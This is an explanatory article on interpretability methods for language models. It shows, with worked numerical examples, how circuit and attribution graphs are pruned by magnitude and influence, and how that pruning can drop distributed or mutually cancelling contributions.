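# Distributed and cancelling contributions lost when circuit graphs are pruned by magnitude

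## How a circuit graph is built and pruned

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. Much of this work concerns language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. Researchers often explain one behaviour of a model by proposing a circuit, which is a subgraph of the model's computation. Each node in the graph is a component, meaning any internal part treated as a unit, and each edge represents how strongly one component acts on another.

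A graph of the whole computation is too large for a person to read, so researchers score its nodes and edges and delete those with scores that are small in absolute value, which is called magnitude pruning. The remaining nodes and edges form the kept graph, and the rest of the full computation is the pruned remainder. Whether the kept graph still explains the model depends on what the remainder contained, which depends on how researchers score the nodes and edges.

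### The residual stream as a running sum

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers containing attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information from the positions of earlier tokens to the current one, while MLPs are small feed-forward networks that work on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector they receive. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this accumulating vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The outputs of the heads within a layer also add together. The usual description stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying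 each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products.

At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to get a logit for each vocabulary item. A higher logit means a higher probability. Multiplication distributes over a sum, so each token's logit splits into a term for the embedding, a term for each head and a term for each MLP. For example, a logit of 5.0 might consist of 0.5 from the embedding, 4.0 from one head, −1.5 from a second head and 2.0 from an MLP. Negative terms are normal, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what an earlier part had written there.

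Layer normalisation rescales each layer's input by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only if one treats that factor as a constant for the given input. The split also covers only direct contributions. A head in an early layer changes the input to every later MLP, but any resulting change in an MLP's output appears under the MLP's term, not the head's. Researchers need a graph to trace these indirect effects, and they have built two main kinds.

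### Edges between heads and layers

The older family uses whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes. Each component receives the sum of all earlier outputs, so an edge runs from every component to every later one. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, an early language model that is tiny by present standards.

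The basic way to test whether an edge or node matters is ablation, which means replacing its output with something uninformative, rerunning the model and measuring how much the result changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value that the same component takes on another input. For example, Conmy and colleagues studied how a model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17, and they took replacement values from similar sentences that do not favour any particular ending. They prefer this kind of replacement because, they argue, zeros and averages push the model into states it would never reach by itself. But on two very small transformers built to carry out a known algorithm, their method did badly with values from other inputs and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

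Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it ablates the incoming edges one at a time and measures how much further the output distribution moves from that of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. On the "1517" task it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. The order in which ACDC visits the edges is a free choice, but it affected the result in one of the cases they report.

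ACDC runs the model at least once for every candidate edge, so it quickly becomes slow as the number of edges grows. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from gradients. If an edge carries the value e on the original input and e′ on the other input, and g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to e, then the estimated effect of the ablation is (e′ − e)·g, the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this to edges, under the name edge attribution patching, and obtained scores for all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass.

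The estimate is rough. When Syed and colleagues compared it with real ablations on a small model that completes Python documentation strings, the two agreed only weakly (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line suggested that the gradient overstated effects by about a factor of two. The estimate was off for the outlying edges they examined because the output changed quickly at first as they shifted the edge towards its other value and then levelled off, while the gradient measures only the starting slope. Even so, edges ranked by the estimate generally matched circuits drawn by human researchers better than ACDC's did.

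A later comparison favors ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by a refined gradient method recovered only 2–15%. The refined method averages the gradient over several points between the two values. The two studies used different models and different tests. Syed and colleagues counted how many edges a circuit shared with one drawn earlier by humans, while the 2026 results come from running the circuit. Running the circuit seems the more relevant test of what the model computes, since a human-drawn circuit may be incomplete, as Syed and colleagues concede.

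### Edges between features

Heads and MLPs are coarse units that each take part in many unrelated behaviours. Single neurons are not much better, since a typical neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned directions in the model's internal space that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning a person can name, such as Polish surnames.

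The tool for MLPs is the transcoder, a trained substitute that predicts a layer's output from its input using sparsely active features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the MLP's input, plus a constant, with negative values set to zero. The feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by this activation, to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output, plus a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any one input. Transcoders simplify circuit analysis because the influence of one feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's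 encoder vector. Of these two factors, only the activation depends on the prompt.

The most influential version of this approach comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, they replaced all of a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and called the result a replacement model. Each transcoder feature takes its input at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model, with 10 million features, had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a test set of non-trivial prompts.

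Explaining a particular output requires a closer match to the original model, so each prompt gets its own corrected version, called the local replacement model. At every layer and position, it adds back the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. This missing part enters the graph as an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The local replacement model also reuses, unchanged, the attention patterns (the weights with which each head mixes information from earlier positions) and normalisation factors from the original model's run. On that prompt, it matches the original's activations and outputs exactly, but it is not guaranteed to compute them in the same way.

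The attribution graph is a description of this local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. With attention and normalisation frozen, every direct interaction between features is linear, and the weight of an edge is

A = a·w

where a is the activation of the source feature and w is the linear weight from source to target. The weight w already adds together all the direct routes between the two, including those through frozen attention heads and those from each of the layers the source writes to. The input that a feature receives, before its activation threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges.

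Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has three incoming edges. One source has activation 2.0 and weight 0.6, which gives an edge of +1.2. Another has activation 1.5 and weight −0.4, which gives an edge of −0.6. An error node supplies +0.3. The sum is 0.9, so if the threshold is 0.5, the feature is active with a value of 0.9. If the sum were 0.4, the feature would be inactive and by default would not appear in the graph. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, stress that these edge values are exact direct effects, provided attention patterns and normalisation are held fixed, and not gradient approximations of the kind used for heads and layers.

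Freezing the attention patterns loses information before any edge is pruned. Elhage and colleagues had shown that the choice of positions a head draws on is separable from the content it moves, and a graph built with frozen patterns keeps the content but not the reasons for the choice. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" traces it to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention. They report that this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

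In one case where the method worked, Hanna and Ameisen gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model a prompt ending "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model continued with "an". In the graph, features for the word "accountant" feed features that promote "a" or "an", which suggests that the model determined the noun before the article.

### Three rules for deleting small scores

These graphs are so large that they have to be pruned. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the research model, an average of 88 features are active per token, compared with 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. An edge can run from any active feature to any other at a later layer and the same or a later position. By a rough count, a 20-token prompt then yields about three quarters of a million edges between features in the research model and over five million in Haiku. This is consistent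 with their remark that edges can number in the millions even on short prompts. Other designs produce smaller graphs that still need pruning. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, reports about a thousand nodes and 100,000 edges after merging nodes across positions.

The simplest pruning rule is a fixed cut-off, as in ACDC, which deletes anything that scores below τ. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit but allows it to drift further from the full model. How much further depends on how τ is defined. In the original algorithm, τ limits the additional drift from each deletion, so thousands of deletions can each pass the test while the drift accumulates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead defines τ as a limit on the circuit's total drift from the full model.

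Top-k pruning sets the size of the kept graph in advance. Edge attribution patching sorts all edges by absolute score and keeps the first k, regardless of what the rest add up to. Dunefsky and colleagues make a similar selection at each step. They start from a late feature, keep only its most important contributors, then repeat the process for each of those. Once they drop a feature, they don't trace its inputs along that path.

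Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by influence, which is the summed strength of a node's paths to the output, computed from absolute, normalised edge weights. They keep nodes from the top of the list for as long as the running total stays within 80% of all influence. They then prune the edges among the remaining nodes in the same way, with a threshold of 98%. They describe both thresholds as arbitrary, picked by hand to balance preserving important paths against keeping the graph manageable. The node threshold has a large effect on the size of the graph. For one prompt asking the model to complete an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 90% left 137, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27.

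The rules keep different parts of the same invented list of contributions: 4.0, −2.5, 1.5 and 1.0, followed by twenty of 0.1 each. A fixed cut-off at 0.5 keeps the first four. A top-3 list keeps 4.0, −2.5 and 1.5. A cumulative rule uses shares of the total absolute value, which is 11.0. The three largest contributions make up 73% of it and the four largest 82%. An 80% rule that stops before crossing the threshold, as Ameisen and colleagues' published code does for nodes, therefore keeps three. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines the kept set as the smallest one that reaches the threshold, which here has four. All of these rules rank by absolute value, so −2.5 comes ahead of 1.5. They also all delete the twenty small contributions, which add up to 2.0, more than the third-largest score.

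With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. The probe-prompting work, with a default threshold of 95%, reports a typical reduction from 600–5,000 features to 200–700. The pruned graph is often still too large for a person to take in; Ameisen and colleagues describe hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They therefore reduce it further by hand, grouping features with related roles into "supernodes" and publishing a diagram of the part they judge most noteworthy. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour such a diagram accounts for, because it often leaves out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. The published figure therefore shows only a selection from the pruned graph, and its omissions are in addition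 to any loss from pruning.

### From the kept graph to the model

Readers of these graphs usually want to infer how the model computes from the mechanism shown in the kept graph. In the Qwen-3 example, they would infer that the model picks "an" because it has already represented "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by setting the planning features to zero in the model, and found that it did worse at producing "an". Ameisen and colleagues likewise treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses to check by experiment. But an experiment of this sort tests a part that survived pruning. It can confirm that the "accountant" features matter and still leave open how much of the choice of "an" they account for and what the deleted parts were doing.

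An inference from the pruned graph to the model can fail in three ways. First, the deleted features might include several hundred that each push "an" up very slightly but together outweigh the "accountant" path. This is a distributed contribution, a large joint effect whose parts are too small to survive pruning. Second, there might be cancellation, where a deleted path of opposite sign largely offsets the "accountant" path, so that the path in the diagram makes little net difference to the output. Third, the model might choose the article by a computation the transcoders never learned. That computation enters the graph as error nodes with no inputs to trace, so even the unpruned graph does not contain the mechanism.

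## What a share of retained influence measures

Ameisen and colleagues report that the tenfold cut in nodes under their default settings reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. That 20% is a loss of influence, or of a score built on influence, and neither is a percentage of the model's output because of how the algorithm computes influence. If the figure were a percentage of output, the deleted nodes could not hide much, either as a distributed contribution or through cancellation.

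### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm starts from a table of edge weights, with a row for each target node and a column for each source. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, then divides each row by its sum, so that the inputs to each target add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, an entry of 0.3 means that the source supplies 30% of the target's input, measured in absolute value. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but their published code takes absolute values.

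Features also act on the output through other features. The strength of a path is the product of the entries of A along it. Squaring A gives the summed strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, cubing it gives the same for three steps, and the total over all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forwards. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B.

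If the graph includes several candidate next tokens, the algorithm averages their rows, weighted by each token's probability. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, include enough candidates to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten. The average does not record which candidate a feature favours, so a feature that promotes the second most likely token counts in the same way as one that promotes the most likely token.

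Suppose an output receives +3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q. Their shares of the total absolute contribution are 0.75 and 0.25, which are also their influences on the output. P receives equal amounts from two earlier features, R and S, while Q receives input only from R. R's influence is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and S's is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

These four numbers add up to 2, not 1, because a path counts once for every node on it. Influence can be described by a random walk that starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. A node's influence is the chance that the walk passes through it, and the total influence is the average number of steps. Keeping 80% of the influence therefore means keeping nodes that receive 80% of the expected visits, not necessarily nodes that produce 80% of the output.

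The algorithm next ranks the nodes and applies the 80% threshold. In the example, P and R together hold 69% of the total. Adding S would bring the share to 87.5%, so the algorithm stops and deletes both S and Q.

The algorithm then prunes edges. It recomputes the shares using only the surviving nodes, and scores each edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it enters. (An output token has no influence on itself, so the algorithm uses its probability instead.) It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they make up 98% of the total score. Because the shares are recomputed, R now counts as the source of all of P's input, although it supplied only half in the full graph. The 98% is a share of the graph that remained after node pruning, and contains no information about the deleted nodes.

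Ameisen and colleagues picked both thresholds by hand and offer "percentage of influence lost" only as a very rough interpretation. Some graphs also lose nodes before this procedure begins. Hanna and Ameisen trace at most the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory, so when a prompt activates more than that, the 80% may refer to a graph that already lacks its least influential features.

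### Three contributions to one output

Suppose an output receives direct contributions of +6, −5 and +1. The net total (the sum with signs) is +2, and the gross total (the sum of the absolute values) is 12. Influence shares are fractions of the gross total, so here they are 50%, 42% and 8%.

At a threshold of 80%, the published pseudocode keeps only the +6, because adding the −5 would take the running total to 92%. The pruned graph then shows a single contribution of +6, three times the true net effect of +2. Hanna and Ameisen instead take the smallest set that reaches 80%, which contains the +6 and the −5. The resulting graph shows a net contribution of +1, half the true effect.

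| Stopping rule at 80% | Kept | Share of influence kept | Net shown | True net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before crossing the threshold | +6 | 50% | +6 | +2 |
| Smallest set that reaches the threshold | +6, −5 | 92% | +1 | +2 |

Setting negative weights to zero does not help, because it always removes the −5. The shares of +6 and +1 become 86% and 14%. The pseudocode's rule would then keep nothing, since the +6 alone accounts for more than 80%.

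In a graph with thousands of nodes, the two rules usually differ by one node with a small share, so the choice between them matters much less than it does here. The trouble with signs does not shrink in this way. If pruning deletes a share ε of a gross total G, the deleted contributions can add up to anything between −εG and +εG. Relative to a net total N, the error can be as large as

εG / |N|

When all contributions have the same sign, G equals |N|, and losing 20% of the influence on the output means losing 20% of the effect. In the example, G is six times N, so losing 20% of the influence could in principle remove contributions that add up to 120% of the effect. The retained share can't show whether this has happened, because the algorithm discards the signs, and therefore the net total, in its first step.

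### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues also use two scores to judge how much of the computation a graph captures. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight given to those with more influence. The replacement score is the share of influence from input tokens to the output that travels only through non-error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the replacement score as the fraction of complete token-to-output paths made up entirely of features.

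The completeness score gives partial credit for each explained step, while the replacement score falls with every extra step. Suppose a token feeds one feature, which feeds a second, which feeds the output, and that at each of the three steps 10% of the input comes from an error node. Every node gets 90% of its input from identified sources, so the completeness score is 0.90. The chance that a walk back from the output reaches the token rather than an error node is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so the replacement score is 0.73. On one prompt from a patent text, two kinds of transcoder had nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

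To apply the scores to a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the deleted nodes as error. This is a sensible convention, since the reader can no longer trace what those nodes did. For the acronym prompt mentioned earlier, this gives:

| Node threshold | Completeness score | Nodes kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

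The threshold and the score are different quantities, and at the default setting the score is ten points lower than the threshold. Some of the distance from 1 in each row comes from the transcoder's own errors and would remain without any pruning. Completeness also falls much faster per deleted node as the threshold is lowered. Going from 0.95 to 0.90 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes only 28 and reduces it by 0.12. Pruning by influence is attractive mainly because deleting the long tail seems to lose little completeness. But the score uses absolute values, so it would be the same whether the 99 nodes cancelled each other out or all pushed in one direction.

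The earlier example has the same problem. If all three contributions come from features, the output's completeness share is 0.50 when the graph keeps only the +6, and 0.92 when it keeps the +6 and the −5. The second graph shows only half of the net effect, even though its share is close to 1.

Other researchers have extended the scores to smaller and more selective graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses versions of the scores from Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring features and graphs. These versions credit only features that belong to a named group, and they assign scores to the hand-simplified diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score. The paper's glossary defines influence as a signed contribution and then ranks features by its absolute value. In the original algorithm, influence is already unsigned at that stage, so a cumulative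 share of influence is not a signed sum in either case.

Scores from different prompts may not be comparable either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* computed both scores without pruning for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and found that both rose with conversation length. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including that longer conversations spread the computation over more features, but does not test them. A higher score on a longer prompt is therefore weak evidence that the graph explains the output better.

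*DifFRACT* instead reports a share of the actual value. The target of each graph is a single feature in an image-generating model, and the paper measures how much of that feature's input, after subtracting a constant, the pruned graph supplies. For features in the part of the model that processes the image, the kept features supplied 46%, error nodes 30% and the model's inputs 12%, with thresholds and pruning accounting for the rest. For features in the part that processes the text prompt, the kept features supplied 84%. These are shares of a net total, because a feature's input is the signed sum of its incoming edges. Completeness cannot measure how much of that total the graph supplies.

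### From a small lost share to a small lost effect

The inference from "pruning lost 20% of the influence" to "pruning lost about 20% of the effect" needs at least three premises:

- A node's influence predicts how much changes when researchers ablate that node alone.
- The effect of removing many nodes together is the sum of the effects of removing each one.
- A sum of absolute values is close enough to the sum with signs.

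There is evidence that influence predicts the effect of ablating a single feature better than simpler scores do. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature, one at a time, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output distribution changed. Influence, which includes indirect paths, predicted the size of this change better than the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output did. The direct edge weight, in turn, predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

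They then tested influence between pairs of features, again on 20 prompts. They ablated the earlier feature of each pair and recorded the change in the later one's activation as a fraction of its original value. The Spearman correlation between influence and this change was 0.72. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect. This is good support for a method that has to choose a few dozen features from several hundred.

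The Spearman correlation of 0.72 is weaker support for reading influence as a percentage. Spearman correlation compares only rank orders, so it would be just as high if the true effects were proportional to the square of influence. The 0.72 also concerns effects on other features, whereas pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the output.

Part of the agreement may also come from the experiment's design. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed in their interventions, as they did when building the graphs, and they point out that this nearly forces direct effects between features to match the graph. Such a test is therefore more informative about indirect effects. When they perturbed both the local replacement model and the original model, the resulting changes were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably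 over further layers. Influence sums over paths of every length, including the long ones, for which this evidence is weakest.

Their steering experiments give another reason not to equate influence with effect size. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change a prediction meaningfully, so they had to use negative multiples of the original values. Their graph for the acronym "DAG" shows a feature that promotes an A in the second position. Reversing the sign of its activation had only a minor effect on the output, and the effect became clear only when they multiplied the activation by −5. They attribute this partly to the feature acting alone, whereas the corresponding group for D has six features. They also suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, in which case the measured effect understates the real one.

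Every ablation behind the 0.72 removed a single feature, so the figure does not test whether effects add up when several are removed. In the graph, the inputs to a feature add up exactly, but the feature then applies a threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and receives three inputs of 0.4, giving it an activation of 1.2. Removing any one input lowers the activation by 0.4, to 0.8. If effects added up, removing two would lower the activation by 0.8, but the remaining 0.4 is below the threshold, so the feature switches off and the whole 1.2 is lost.

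Removing components together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of removing each one separately. Ameisen and colleagues note that initially inactive components might respond to an ablation and dampen its effect, which would make separate losses a poor guide to the combined loss. Pruning deletes hundreds of nodes together, and many small edges can have a large joint effect, so the inference depends most heavily on the assumption that separate losses predict the combined loss. Testing that assumption requires removing the whole deleted set at once.

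These experiments also don't test whether sign can be ignored. KL divergence is never negative, whichever way the output moves, and in the comparison between features, Ameisen and colleagues took absolute values of the measured changes because influence has no sign. A feature that raises a later one by 30% therefore counts the same as one that lowers it by 30%. Even if the correlation were perfect, the reader would still get the wrong net total in the case of the +6, −5 and +1.

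### Reasons for discarding signs

Absolute values have a clear advantage for choosing which nodes to display. They rank the −5 second, whereas signed values would rank it last, below the +1, and pruning would systematically remove nodes that oppose the output.

There is also a numerical argument for removing negative scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that traces how sentences in a prompt and in the model's earlier text influence its later sentences. The nodes are sentences, not features, but the sum over paths has the same form as B. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and makes each sentence's inputs add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz argue that passing negative scores along the graph would flip signs repeatedly, make magnitudes unstable and cancel information. They point to older explanation methods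 for neural networks that suppress negative signals for similar reasons.

They tested this by removing the constraints. One variant dropped the normalisation but still set negative scores to zero, and another used the raw scores with their signs. They judged each version by deleting prompt sentences in order of attributed importance and tracking the probability of the original answer, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. In an illustrated example with raw scores, flipped signs erased the influence of key prompt sentences, and magnitudes grew until a single irrelevant sentence appeared to matter.

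The effect of signs is less clear in the measurements than in this example. On 100 question-answering inputs with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, using scores from deleting one sentence at a time, CAGE obtained 0.250 on a test where lower is better. Dropping normalisation raised this to 0.325, and also allowing negative scores raised it only to 0.332, so most of the increase came from the missing normalisation. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.179, 0.205 and 0.254, so signs appeared to matter more there. However, a second deletion test on the same model showed almost no difference between the last two versions (0.183 and 0.180). When the scores came from attention and gradients instead, all three versions performed about equally well on both models.

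Walker and Ewetz did not test a version that keeps signs and normalises by the sum of absolute values. Its magnitudes could not explode, because a signed sum over paths is never larger in size than the unsigned sum, which is at most 1. Signs would still flip along some paths, correctly, because a feature that suppresses a suppressor helps the output. The drawback is that paths with opposite signs would cancel. In the small graph with P, Q, R and S, the score of R would fall from 0.625 to 0.125, because its path through Q opposes its path through P. A ranking by that score might delete R even though it feeds both of the output's direct inputs. But multiplying the signed score by the output's gross input of 4 gives +0.5, which is R's net contribution to the output if one ignores thresholds and can't be calculated from the unsigned score.

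## Contributions spread over many small edges

Pruning can distort a graph even when all contributions have the same sign, because it can delete a distributed contribution. More precisely, a set of deleted parts makes a distributed contribution if it meets three conditions:

- Each part scores too low to survive the pruning rule.
- Removing all the parts together changes the target substantially, for example by switching a feature off or changing the most likely next token.
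- A few of the parts cannot do the work of the whole set.

Whether a contribution counts as distributed depends on the pruning rule and on which components the graph uses as nodes. Two hundred neurons in one MLP may each have a negligible effect on the output but together form one strong edge in a graph whose nodes are whole MLPs.

The last condition excludes redundancy, where several parts can each produce the effect alone. If a feature needs an input of 5 and receives three edges of 6, any one of them is enough. (Sometimes redundancy appears only under ablation, because backup components take over when the usual ones fail.) Removing one part at a time can't separate redundancy from a distributed contribution, but removing all parts except one can:

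| | Remove one part | Remove all but one | Remove all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed contribution | Little or no change | Large change | Large change |
| Redundancy | Little or no change | Little or no change | Large change |
| Interference | No change | No change | No change |

Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that never activate together. Ameisen and colleagues call the weights between such pairs interference and note that they can be large, even though they have no effect on real inputs. These weights don't appear in a graph for one prompt, where an edge is the weight times the source's activation, but they clutter any graph drawn from the weights alone. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation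 to games. Rescaling each weight by how strongly the two features tend to be active together removed many of these. It also turned many extremely small weights into strong connections, so the size of a weight can overstate or understate how much a connection matters.

### A feature with 203 inputs

Suppose a feature is active when its input exceeds 5. Three edges contribute 1.0 each, and two hundred edges contribute 0.02 each. The total is 3 + 4 = 7, so the feature is active, and the small edges supply more of its input than the large ones.

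| Pruning rule | Small edges kept | Input shown | Enough to activate the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.05 | 0 | 3.0 | No |
| Top 3 | 0 | 3.0 | No |
| 70% cumulative share | 95 | 4.9 | No |
| 80% cumulative share | 130 | 5.6 | Yes |

The inputs left by a cut-off or a top-3 list would not be enough to make the feature fire. The 80% rule keeps enough inputs, but it leaves 133 edges into one feature, which is too many for a reader to follow.

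The 80% in this table is a share of one feature's input. Ameisen and colleagues apply their threshold to influence across the whole graph, which doesn't guarantee 80% for any particular feature. Suppose the output depends equally on this feature and on a second one with a single input of 7. If we ignore everything further back, an 80% threshold keeps both features, the second feature's only source, and one or two of the first feature's three large sources, depending on the stopping rule, but none of its small ones. The pruned graph then accounts for all of the second feature's input but only 1 or 2 out of 7 of the first feature's.

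Testing the edges one at a time does not reveal the problem. Removing a small edge lowers the input to 6.98 and removing a large one lowers it to 6, so the feature stays active in all 203 tests. A test that recorded only whether the feature was active would score every edge zero. Researchers could instead delete edges in sequence and restore any whose loss switches the feature off, but the result would depend on the order. Starting with the small edges leaves 104 edges, and starting with the large ones leaves 153.

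The example assumes that all the small edges push the same way. If their signs were random, two hundred edges of 0.02 would typically sum to only about 0.3 in either direction, and deleting them would be fairly harmless. A long tail of small edges is a problem mainly when the edges have something in common. In attribution graphs, they may all represent fragments of the same concept.

### One concept divided among many features

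Transcoders often learn many narrow features instead of one general feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew.

When several of these narrow features are active on the same prompt, they divide the effect that one general feature would have. In the example above, fifty of the small edges could come from one concept split fifty ways. A single feature for that concept would have an edge of 1.0, as large as any edge that survives pruning. Splitting also matters when researchers average scores over many prompts. A feature with an edge of 1.0 on one prompt in twelve has an average score of 0.08, so a cut-off of 0.1 would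 delete it even though it was important on that prompt.

Grouping related features into supernodes can reverse some of the splitting. On the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as a unit because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. If the two hundred small edges in the example came from four such groups, grouping would produce four edges of 1.0, and even a cut-off of 0.5 would keep the full input of 7.

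This works only if researchers group features before they prune. Ameisen and colleagues form their supernodes after pruning, so a feature that fell below the threshold can't join its group. To group first, researchers would need some idea of what thousands of features do before knowing which ones matter. Automatic clustering might help, but Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their edges, and found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) recommend pruning first and interpreting later, because describing more features takes more work.

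A supernode also hides whether it contains a single strong feature or fifty weak ones. Some of its features may also respond to unrelated things. In a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the supernode for his name includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction, but the diagram doesn't show how well a supernode meets this standard. Different features may also be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalises.

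Cross-layer transcoders do some grouping automatically. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features at the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. However, the longer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits that interaction.

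### Many rough rules for one sum

Arithmetic is probably the best-documented case of many small contributions jointly determining an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, they found neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is highly active on subtraction prompts with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Each such neuron raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, only slightly, but the increases add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

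Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons in the middle and late layers by their individual effects, separately for each arithmetic operator, and replaced the low-ranked ones with their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, was enough for the model to answer correctly. That comes to 3,200 neurons per operator, far too many to draw. An automatic test matched 91% of them to at least one recognisable pattern, or heuristic. A graph of whole heads and MLPs is much simpler, with a few heads and most of the MLPs accounting for 96% of performance, but it doesn't show the heuristics inside the MLPs. The study used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the figures describe only successful arithmetic.

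A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a graph of only the strongest heuristics could mislead. One neuron adds 2.0 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, and another adds 1.0 to every number that ends in 8. Twenty more neurons each add 0.05 to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all these patterns, so it gets 4.0, while every other number gets at most 3.0. A cut-off of 0.1 removes the twenty small contributions and leaves 158, 168 and 178 tied. A reader would conclude that the model estimates the size of the answer and its last digit, but couldn't explain why it picks the right number. The largest contribution doesn't explain the choice among these three, because it raises them all equally.

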